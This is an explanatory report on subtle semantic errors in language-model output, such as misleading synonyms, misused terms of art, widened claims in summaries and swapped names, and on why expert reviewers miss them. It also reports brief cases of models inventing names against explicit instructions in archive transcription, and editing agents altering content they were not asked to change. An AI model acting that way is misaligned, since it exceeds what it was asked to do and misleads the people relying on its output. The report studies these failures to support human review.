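# Subtle semantic errors in language-model output and why expert reviewers miss them

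## What is a subtle semantic error?

A subtle semantic error is a false sentence whose wording looks normal. One word, number or qualifier has been replaced by another that fits the sentence but changes its meaning. Language models, which write text by predicting piece by piece what is likely to come next, sometimes make such errors when people use them to summarise reports, translate, edit drafts or answer questions. In medicine, law, finance and science, the usual safeguard is an expert who reads the draft before anyone relies on it, and this works only if the expert notices the error.

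### Two conditions

A subtle semantic error changes the meaning of a text in a way that matters to someone who relies on it, but leaves the text fluent, on topic and plausible, so the reader has no obvious reason to question it.

Translation researchers have long made a similar distinction. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, separate fluency, which a judge can assess largely from the translation alone, from adequacy, the degree to which the translation keeps the meaning of the original. A fluent translation can still reverse who did what to whom or change a name.

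Suppose a small firm pays five salaries of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 250 thousand. The source text reads "the median salary is 40,000", where the median is the middle value when the salaries are ordered by size. A model summarises this as "the average salary is 40,000". The salaries add up to 400 thousand, so the average is 80 thousand, twice the figure in the summary. Anyone who multiplies the summary's figure by five to get the wage bill will get 200 thousand, half the true total.

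The false sentence reads as well as the true one, and a reviewer who checks the figure against the source will find 40,000 there. "Average" is a misleading synonym, a word that passes for an equivalent of the correct one but means something different in this context. The error goes unnoticed because people use "average" loosely for any typical value, while "median" is a term of art, a word with a fixed technical meaning in its field. If the top salary were 50 thousand instead of 250 thousand, the average would also be 40 thousand, and the same swap would not make the sentence false. So one can't tell from the two words alone whether the swap is an error.

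Changing a detail in a text doesn't always introduce an error, and how often it does depends on the kind of text. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, created false newspaper passages by automatically replacing words, but excluded synonyms because they too often left the passage true. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model corrupt good answers with minimal edits and then checked a sample by hand. The edits had made 92% of 64 answers to technical questions invalid, but only 59% of 32 pieces of creative writing, where changing a detail often does no harm.

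### What can change

One can sort the errors by what was altered. The sentences below are constructed, though several copy a confusion that somebody has documented.

| What changed | Correct | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | The minister denied the allegation. | The minister refuted the allegation. |
| Term of art | The price-to-earnings ratio is 12.6. | The price-to-book ratio is 12.6. |
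| Number or unit | The tax is 40 cents per gallon. | The tax is 40 cents per barrel. |
| Negation | The biopsy did not rule out cancer. | The biopsy ruled out cancer. |
| Qualifier | Some patients improved within a week. | Most patients improved within a week. |
| Modal verb | The landlord may inspect the flat in May. | The landlord shall inspect the flat in May. |
| Tense or scope | The drug lowered blood pressure in 80 volunteers. | The drug lowers blood pressure. |
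| Cause for correlation | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. | Coffee prevented strokes. |
| Expansion of an acronym | She received MSO4 (morphine sulfate). | She received MSO4 (magnesium sulfate). |

How often each kind of error occurs depends on the writer and the subject. In a study of human writing carried out at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections that its newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. A wrong word accounted for 121 of them and a wrong number, date or unit for 79. Only 30 involved a whole phrase, and 4 were grammatical errors. The word errors included 18 synonyms (such as "sales" for "operating profit") and 14 antonyms. The 11 mistakes of unit or period included "barrel" for "gallon". The count covers only errors that somebody caught after publication.

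The same team then examined 620 false model answers from two existing collections. Only one involved a wrong unit, a wrong order of magnitude or the mistyped characters typical of Japanese. When the models got a number wrong, the wrong number usually had as many digits as the right one. The comparison is rough, since the builders of one collection had deliberately provoked its errors. If it holds, though, a model's wrong numbers tend to be about the right size, which makes them hard to catch for a reader who relies on a sense of scale.

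Models also misuse terms of art in their own writing. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 long financial texts to five models and had experts review what the models wrote about them. Misused terminology was one of three recurring problems, along with factual inaccuracies and breaks in reasoning. In law, a term's fixed meaning may apply only within one document, because a contract can define its own terms. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 7,500 contracts with planted flaws, therefore uses "misaligned terminology" to cover both clashes with established legal definitions and inconsistent use of terms the contract itself defines.

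Much of the meaning of legal text depends on modal verbs, since "may" gives a permission and "shall" imposes a duty. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that a model translating legal text into logical rules turned a permission to close a complaint, once the consumer consents, into an obligation to close it. The error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur in later ones.

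For tense and scope, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the most exact definitions. They looked for three shifts between a scientific text and its summary:

- A quantified claim about the people studied becomes a generic one ("parental warmth is protective").
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

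The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. Across the models tested in March 2025, the excess of broad conclusions in summaries over the originals reached 73% for one model and was at most 20% for the Claude models. Each of these edits is small, and a science journalist might make any of them in good faith.

A causal claim can be wrong because it reverses cause and effect, not only because it treats a correlation as causal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted one such error by changing a sentence in which high inflation forces a central bank to raise interest rates, so that the rate rise causes the inflation. Similar abbreviations also cause errors. In *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, tells staff to write "morphine sulfate" and "magnesium sulfate" in full because readers confuse MSO4 with MgSO4.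 The list also bans trailing zeros in doses, because a reader who misses the decimal point in 1.0 mg will read 10 mg.

No standard classification exists. *ACES* (2023), a test collection for translation, distinguishes 68 phenomena in ten groups, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that published schemes overlap. The nine rows above overlap too (changing "some" to "most" is arguably a change of number). They are useful mainly for showing a reviewer which words to check.

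### Errors that belong elsewhere

Spelling and grammar slips fail the second condition because they are visible on the surface. Iwamoto and colleagues call correcting grammar "proofreading" and correcting facts "revising", and a spell-checker helps only with proofreading. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to make only grammar edits to people's essays still changed the meaning significantly, so the two tasks are harder to separate when a model does the proofreading.

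Invented citations often look plausible, but a reader who looks them up will find that the cited work doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues mention two reports that the consultancy Deloitte prepared for Australian and Canadian authorities, in which readers found fabricated references. A lookup won't catch "average" in place of "median", since both words and the figure are genuine. It also helps only if someone does it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined answers to scholarly questions, and hardly any of them spotted invented citation details until they had a checklist. One noticed only because the model had garbled that expert's own name.

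Omissions are harder to treat as a separate category. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that was in the reference text and is required for safe care, and a hallucination as added information that the reference does not support. An omission can be as harmful as a hallucination. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a construction dispute in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, and the liability came to $14.5 million, over twenty times the contractor's fee.

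A dropped qualifier can be either a subtle semantic error or an omission. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a database command that should delete only inactive accounts but deletes every account because its final condition is missing, and they classify it as a "crucial omission". A workable test is whether the remaining text is false. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is false, or at least unsupported, if the trial covered only 80 young men, so it counts as a subtle semantic error. A summary that reports the benefit correctly but leaves out the side effects contains an omission.

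### Hallucination, faithfulness and truth

The machine-learning literature calls many of these errors hallucinations, but the meaning of that word has shifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through summarisation, where it meant content that the source does not support, to the current loose use for anything fluent and factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that answer a hallucination, but a researcher who studies factual questions would not.

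The disagreement is about whether to judge a text by its faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source text, or by its factual truth, meaning agreement with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, showed that the two can differ. They had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. One example summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year. Conversely, if the payroll document itself had the wrong median, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

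Maynez and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. The intrinsic kind is closer to a subtle semantic error. One system summarised an article that named Sadiq Khan as a candidate's likely rival and Boris Johnson as mayor of London, and its summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The name and the office both come from the article, but the system added the link between them. Liu and colleagues construct a similar case in which the summary keeps the source's revenue figure but states that the company exceeded analysts' expectations, when it missed them.

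If "hallucination" means any model output that is false or unsupported by its source, then some hallucinations are subtle semantic errors and others are plain inventions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in AI-assisted summaries at a Japanese general hospital: 12 contextual errors, 6 fabrications and 1 error of causality. Five of the 6 fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or management, compared with 5 of the 12 contextual errors. The difference is only suggestive because the numbers are so small, but subtle errors may not always be the more dangerous kind.

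### Subtle for whom?

An error that is obvious to one reader can escape another. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of error in Chinese financial documents and grouped them by what a reader needs in order to find them. Recognizing "February 30" as an error takes only general knowledge. Seeing that a price-to-book ratio should be a price-to-earnings ratio takes domain knowledge. Noticing that the text gives 10.9% growth where the table gives 5.7% takes reasoning across the document. Two second-year finance students read 100 of the documents and found 61% of the errors in the first group, 45% in the second and 44% in the third. Two students are a small sample, and they were not experts. But they missed 39% of the errors that need no expertise, so length and tedium must account for part of the difficulty.

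Access to the source text matters as much as knowledge. With the payroll document open, a reader can settle "median" against "average" in seconds. Without it, no amount of statistical training helps, because an average salary of 40,000 is an ordinary thing for a firm to have. Expertise can stand in for the source only where the error collides with something the field knows in general, as a tenfold overdose does. (Even then the knowledge may stay idle: in the Moses illusion, readers pass over a wrong but related word although they know the right one.)

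Gain and colleagues give an even harder example. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's. A translation that picks one without support from the context adds a claim that the original didn't make. To catch this, a reviewer must have the source and notice that it is ambiguous.

### Counting errors in a review

Four quantities describe how a review went. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain one error each. The error frequency, the share of texts with an error before review, is 10%. A reviewer marks 60 of the 100 errors, which makes the detection rate 60%. The reviewer also marks passages in 45 of the 900 correct summaries, and each of these is a false alarm. If the reviewer repairs every error found and breaks nothing else, 40 summaries still contain an error, so the escape rate is 4%. With at most one error per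 text,

escape rate = error frequency × (1 − detection rate) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

Machine-learning researchers call the detection rate "recall". They also report "precision", the share of marks that are correct, which here is 60 out of 105, or 57%. The students in He and colleagues' study reached a precision of 83 to 85%, so about one mark in six was a false alarm.

Suppose a better model makes errors in only 20 of 1,000 summaries and the reviewer works as before. The reviewer finds 12 of the errors and misses 8, but also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 correct summaries, so about four in five of the reviewer's marks are mistaken. If the reviewer loses patience and the detection rate drops to 20%, 16 errors escape. The reviewed text then has only 2.5 times fewer errors than it did with the earlier model, even though the new model makes five times fewer.

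The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or whole notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, a note of 20 sentences would contain at least one about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26).

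In ordinary work, the reviewer sees only the 105 marks, not the 40 errors that escaped, and can't calculate the detection rate or the escape rate from the marks alone. Researchers therefore often insert seeded errors, whose number and location they know, and compute the detection rate from those. They can instead study natural errors, which a model or a person made without being asked to, but then someone has to find another way to determine how many there were.

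## How do language models come to write the wrong word that fits?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's instructions, any source text and its own output so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. This process doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts unless the model goes on to write out such a check, which it generates in the same way.

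### A toy distribution

The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is the softmax:

p(word) = exp(score of the word / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all words

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of word is. At T = 1, the model picks each word with probability proportional to exp(score). As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the word with the highest score.

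Suppose a model is summarising the payroll document, in which the median salary is 40,000 and the average is 80,000. It has written "The", and the next word can only be "median", "average" or "typical". If its input includes the line that gives the median, it might score these words 4, 2.5 and 1 respectively. If its input includes only a later passage that mentions the 40,000 without calling it the median, the scores might be 2, 3 and 1.5, because "average salary" is a common phrase.

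| Input | T | median | average | typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the line with "median" | 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Includes the line with "median" | 0.5 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Lacks that line | 1 | 23.1% | 62.9% | 14.0% |
| Lacks that line | 0.5 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |

With the line in view, the model writes "average" in about one summary in six, and a lower temperature makes the error rarer. Without the line, a lower temperature makes the error more common, and near zero the model makes it every time. Asking again helps in the first case but not in the second. ("Typical" does little harm in either, since it makes no claim about how anyone computed the figure.)

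### Why related words compete

The scores come from training. The model receives a passage, assigns probabilities to the next token and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word follows a given context. If writers continue a certain kind of sentence with "average" six times in ten and with "median" three times in ten, the ideal predictions are 0.6 and 0.3, regardless of which word is right for a particular payroll. The truth of a statement affects the penalty only where it helps to predict the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that the training objectives lead to errors even if the training text contains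 none.

Related words get similar probabilities because of how a typical model computes a score. It represents the context as a list of numbers, h, and each word as another list, u, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. At T = 1, the odds between two candidates are therefore

p(average) / p(median) = exp(h · (u_average − u_median)).

Words that occur in similar contexts acquire similar lists during training. For two such words, the difference in the brackets is small, so the odds between them stay fairly even unless the context bears strongly on how they differ.

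Words can share contexts without sharing a meaning. "Interest rates will … next year" can take either "rise" or "fall", and a sentence about Oregon usually still reads well if it names Washington State instead. Iwamoto and colleagues used this overlap to plant antonyms in newspaper articles. They took the five words closest to the original in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single list of numbers, and kept those that a language model also proposed as opposites. Current models represent context far better than word2vec does and usually distinguish such words, but they can do so only if the context contains the decisive detail and that detail carries enough weight in the scores.

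### Familiar words with a local meaning

Terms of art are hard for language models because a word's everyday sense can be more common in the training text than its technical one, and nothing about the word shows that a narrower definition applies. Contracts are an extreme case, since each can define its own terms. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A and obliges the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether this duty covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. It answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

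Wu and Xiao gave three models multiple-choice questions of this kind, with and without a definition. One set used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and the others drew on commercial contracts, glossaries of Reddit communities and the manual of a cryptocurrency exchange. A model drafted the questions and the answer keys. Two other model runs then checked 20 keys per set against the sources, and the second column shows how many both runs confirmed.

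| Questions | Keys upheld, of 20 | Model | Wrong without definition | Wrong with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabularies (456) | 18 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.5% | 2.9% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Contracts (1,500) | 13 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Reddit glossaries (1,391) | 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.1% | 18.5% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 14.6% | 11.9% |
| Exchange manual (379) | 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.2% | 19.3% |
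| | | GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 16.9% | 13.5% |

The made-up vocabularies give the cleanest result because the experimenters fixed what each term meant. The Reddit and exchange figures are weak evidence because so few of their keys passed the check. The contract sample deliberately includes many hard questions; when it is weighted to represent all 6,529 contract questions, the error rate without the definition is 13.2%.

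In the made-up set, when DeepSeek V4 Flash was given no definitions, its error rate was highest for common words with new meanings. It got 44% of those questions wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words that kept their usual sense. Rarity is therefore not the main problem. Unlike an invented word, a redefined word looks familiar and already has a meaning that fits the sentence.

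In a larger run of 761 made-up questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong answers at its most deterministic setting. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 1. For 93 of the 229 errors (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote left 142 errors uncorrected. These are real examples of the lower half of the toy table, where the wrong word is the most likely one. How often this happens seems to depend on the model as well as the question. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that 59 to 77% of hallucinations from the open-weight model Qwen stayed the same across repeated runs, compared with 16 to 30% for the model Dream.

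Wu and Xiao tested whether the model could fill the gap from its own knowledge by having DeepSeek V4 Flash explain each term before answering, without access to the source. Its accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Giving it the real definition raised accuracy to 96.6%. In the contracts, the real definition corrected only 163 of 320 errors and made 83 right answers wrong, perhaps because definitions often refer to other clauses or exhibits. Some of these cases may also be due to faulty questions.

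Systems that search long documents for relevant passages often don't retrieve the definition. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, the definition appeared in only 29 to 44% of the sets of retrieved passages. Without it, the model's answer can be consistent with every passage the model received and still be wrong under the contract.

### Software terms with a published definition

Many technical terms have a public definition that a model could have learned in training. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. A program deleted a qualifying phrase from 2,678 of them and swapped words in the other 1,940. In the false definition of "ontology", for instance, "relation" replaced "terms" and "aspects" replaced "knowledge".

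The program chose most of the swaps by measuring the similarity between the words' vectors (the lists of numbers that represent them), on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Candidates that scored below 0.55 mostly looked obviously wrong, and those above 0.70 often preserved the meaning, so the team used the range in between. Misleading synonyms seem to fall in this range, where a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning.

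The team then asked six model configurations whether each definition was correct. Five of them rejected 90 to 96% of the false definitions, but also 62 to 84% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 63% of the false definitions and 25% of the correct ones. The gap between the two rates measures how well a model distinguishes correct definitions from false ones. It is 38 points for Opus 4.6 and 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which had caught the most false definitions. Some rejections of correct definitions came from strictness. In a sample of 50 such rejections by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% of the criticisms were accurate. For the other models, most of the criticisms were inaccurate.

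All six models found swapped words more easily than missing phrases. Ejaz and colleagues attribute this to next-word training, which gives a model much practice in judging whether a word fits but none in noticing that words are missing. One false definition of "standby redundancy" said that spare components stay inactive until a failure occurs, omitting "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the definition, supplying the missing phrase in its own explanation.

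Models spot swapped words this well but still write wrong words themselves, and one likely reason is that the swaps were easier to spot. The program picked them largely by general similarity between words, so many fit their sentences imperfectly. When a model writes a wrong word itself, that word has usually scored well in that context, and the same model may score it well again when checking. Having the relevant knowledge isn't always enough to prevent an error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes models that answered the relevant facts correctly one by one but failed a question that required them together.

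### Summaries that widen a claim

Models also make these errors in ordinary tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, had improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks more than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarized this by writing that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, but still reads like a careful medical sentence.

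Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those experts had written for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. This fits the upper half of the toy table, where the right wording is the most likely choice and the error comes from random sampling, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that explanation. They suspect that training on human approval rewards confident, widely applicable answers.

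They counted every claim broader than the original as an overgeneralisation, without checking whether other evidence supported it. That is the right standard for a summary, but some of these claims may be true.

### Transcripts that swap names

Transcription leaves even less room for rewording, since the task is to copy. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 text-recognition systems on 175 pages, scanned from microfilm, from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Four were traditional systems, and the other 13 were vision-language models, which take an image as input and generate text token by token, as a language model does.

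The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the true text. The best vision-language model had a median error rate of 1.7% per page, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional system. A traditional system confuses an "e" with a "c" and often leaves a visible misspelling, but the vision-language models sometimes replaced a person's name with another person's, or one country with another, and the sentence remained fluent. The original was clearly legible in most of the examples, so poor image quality can't explain those errors.

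Such swaps barely change the character error rate. If a 2,000-character page mentions Paraguay once and the transcript has Uruguay instead, the error takes three character edits to correct and adds 0.15 percentage points to the rate. But for a historian looking for evidence of who held a prisoner, that error is worse than thirty misspellings.

Some models also added names to lists of people, despite instructions in the prompt not to invent missing text. Gardella and colleagues give examples without counting the swaps, so their study shows that such errors happen but not how often.

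### Documents that change during editing

When people delegate a series of edits, the model often rewrites the whole document at each step, choosing even the words it copies from a probability distribution. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured the damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), using pairs of edits that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten round trips make 20 edits, and a program written for each field compares the result with the original. The recipe program ignores a reordered ingredient list but heavily penalises 800 grams of butter in place of 200.

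The test covered 19 models and 52 fields, from crystallography to music notation. After 20 edits, the average score had dropped by half. The three best models kept 81% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 72% (GPT-5.4) of the original, by this measure. Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. These percentages depend on the set-up, in which the models also had several irrelevant documents in their input and no user looked at the result between edits. They also depend on length, since GPT-5.4 kept 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens but 60% of one of about 10,000.

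When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, scores fell by a further 6 points on average, even though a model that can search and replace needn't retype everything. Their set-up was basic, but later tests of more complete products also find unwanted changes. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, slides and text documents to three commercial systems, including OpenAI's Codex. The systems delivered a valid file in 92 to 100% of cases, but none of the 510 results both made every required change and left everything else intact. Some failures involved correcting a number in a spreadsheet but replacing the formula behind it, and others involved entering a new deadline but dropping a condition that should have stayed. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document-editing agents, also reports edits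 that look plausible where they occur but damage the document elsewhere.

### How people's errors differ

People also write wrong words that fit. Some of the 234 newspaper corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues sorted concerned synonyms or antonyms, and another 57 concerned a wrong name, such as Washington State for Oregon. In a Japanese set of language models' answers to factual questions, the team also found many names replaced by others of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another.

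The clearest differences come from how people type and handle numbers. In 23 corrections, the writer had typed a word by its sound and the software had converted it to the wrong Japanese characters with the same pronunciation. Another 15 involved the wrong number of digits ("two tons" for 20,000). Together with wrong units, these errors make up 21% of the corrections, but they were almost absent from the model answers the team examined. An editor who has learned to look for missing or extra digits is therefore looking for an error that models seldom make, at least in these collections.

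### Do better models make fewer but subtler errors?

The claim that better models make fewer but subtler errors is plausible, but its two halves need separate evidence.

There is strong evidence that newer models make fewer errors when editing. In a test by Laban and colleagues, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models after 20 edits rose over 16 months from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5.4. In Wu and Xiao's test of local definitions, GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than the DeepSeek models on every set of questions given to both.

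By contrast, newer models mostly overgeneralized more when they summarized research. Peters and Chin-Yee used a simple prompt to get summaries of medical abstracts, then measured how much more often the summaries drew broad conclusions than the originals did. The gap rose from 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for GPT-4.5. It rose from 31 to 69 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, and from −1 to 20 between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison isn't exact, because some models ran through a programming interface and others through a chat window. It also stops in March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Repeating the test with the models of late 2026 would show whether the increase was temporary.

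Calling a model's errors "subtler" can mean that it makes more subtle errors or that a larger share of its errors are subtle. Suppose a weak model makes 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors in 1,000 texts, and a stronger one makes 8 obvious and 12 subtle errors. The share of subtle errors rises from 20% to 60%, while their number falls from 20 to 12. A reviewer who finds mostly obvious errors will catch a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, but fewer errors will still reach readers.

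Wu and Xiao's figures fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra made 72% fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on words in their usual sense (4.2% against 14.8%), but only 17% fewer on redefined common words (36.5% against 44.2%). Astra's remaining errors are concentrated where the wrong answer sounds most natural. The two models come from different companies, and the 4.2% is based on six wrong answers.

Laban and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the kind of errors models make. They split each model's losses into deletion, where parts of the document disappear, and corruption, where parts are present but wrong. Weaker models' losses came mostly from deletion, and frontier models' mostly from corruption. A missing section is easier to notice than an altered one, at least for a reader who knows roughly how long the document should be. But corruption isn't always subtle. About 80% of the total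 loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points, even in the best models. Stronger models had these large losses later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors. This doesn't fit well with the idea that small errors simply replace large ones as models improve.

Detection tools provide mixed, indirect evidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compares an Apple model that runs on the user's device with other small models. The Apple model's summaries stayed closest to their sources, and its confident errors were the hardest to recognise from surface features such as length, hedging and stated confidence. But it readily made up answers to questions with a false premise, so it was not better in every respect. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that detectors that use a model's internal numbers work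 less well on text from larger models. It suggests this is because the text includes true facts that the smaller model used for detection hasn't learned. The detectors would then raise more false alarms even if the larger models' errors were no subtler.

None of these experiments gave the same readers errors from a weaker and a stronger model and compared the detection rates. The claim that stronger models make subtler errors therefore rests mainly on the kinds of error that remain, although there is good evidence that they make fewer errors in some tasks.

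## Why do readers miss a wrong word that fits?

Readers usually compare a sentence with what they know only until the two match well enough, so they often miss a wrong word that is closely related to the right one. Psychologists have studied this effect, called the Moses illusion, since 1981, mostly with trivia questions that contain a wrong name. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that the story is about Noah.

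### The first experiments

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the first experiments, which Erickson and Mattson ran in 1981. The instructions warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable as worded. Participants still answered four Moses-type questions as if nothing were wrong in 52% of cases. Erickson and Mattson checked whether each person knew the right name and counted only the questions where they did, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

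In a second experiment, participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and accepted 27% of the false ones. A third experiment varied the wrong name, and replacing "Moses" with "Nixon" removed the illusion, so people read the name and are willing to object to it. They have trouble noticing the error only when the name could plausibly belong in the story.

Several simpler explanations fail, including the idea that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how Reder and Kusbit tested this. They told some participants to overlook wrong names and answer the intended question, and others to say "can't say" whenever a name was wrong. If people noticed the errors anyway, overlooking them should have been harder because it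 adds a step, but the participants told to overlook them answered faster and made fewer mistakes.

Speckmann and Unkelbach made it easy to object by listing "can't say" among the answers to every question. Their 98 students still gave the Moses answer to 49% of the questions with a wrong name. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers. This reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort can't be the main cause either.

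People don't skip the wrong word. When Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time, participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong name when they missed it than when they caught it. Poor recall doesn't explain the misses either. Participants who studied the true facts shortly before the test answered normal questions faster and more accurately, but caught no more of the wrong names. If the same holds for professional work, a reviewer who reads up on a subject before checking a draft may not catch more of its wrong words.

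### Partial matching

Reder and her colleagues concluded that readers miss the error because of how they compare the question with memory. In their account, called partial matching, words such as "animals" and "ark" activate the reader's memory of the story, and the reader checks the question against that memory without requiring every word to match exactly. Readers accept "Moses" because Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water, but they reject "Nixon", who has no connection to the story.

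Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe a later version of this account, in which readers check for errors in two passes. The first pass flags a possible mismatch, and the second is a careful inspection that may confirm it. If the first pass doesn't flag a wrong word, the reader never makes the second, in which the relevant knowledge would expose the error.

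In the payroll example, readers could miss the error in "the average salary is 40,000" in the same way. Even if they can define both "average" and "median", nothing in the sentence prompts them to recall either definition.

Loose matching is usually useful because questions rarely repeat a fact in the words in which a person learned it. Kamas and colleagues mention a man with an extraordinary memory who struggled to recognise faces because their expressions kept changing. Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue more broadly that listeners and readers build a representation of language that is "good enough" for the task at hand, which is usually to make a suitable reply. "Two" is a suitable reply to someone who has confused Moses with Noah. Checking a discharge summary requires a finer comparison than conversation does.

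### Similar meanings, similar sounds

Readers miss more wrong words when those words are closer in meaning to the right ones, as they should if partial matching is right. *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's doctoral thesis (2002), tabulates two decades of experiments. In one by van Oostendorp and de Mul, readers missed 29% of closely related names and 16% of less related ones. In another, by van Jaarsveld and colleagues, the figures were about 25% and 10%.

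The contrast is larger between closely related errors and ones that are plainly out of place. In Raposo and Marques (2013), *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension*, 17 people in a brain scanner had 4.5 seconds to judge each statement. They correctly judged 77% of the clearly false statements, such as one in which hunters kill Bambi's mother on a beach. They correctly judged 38% when the error was closely related to the truth, as when the wicked stepmother tries to kill Cinderella with a poisoned apple. Some of them may not have known the stories, but they still missed 60% of the errors about facts they later showed they knew.

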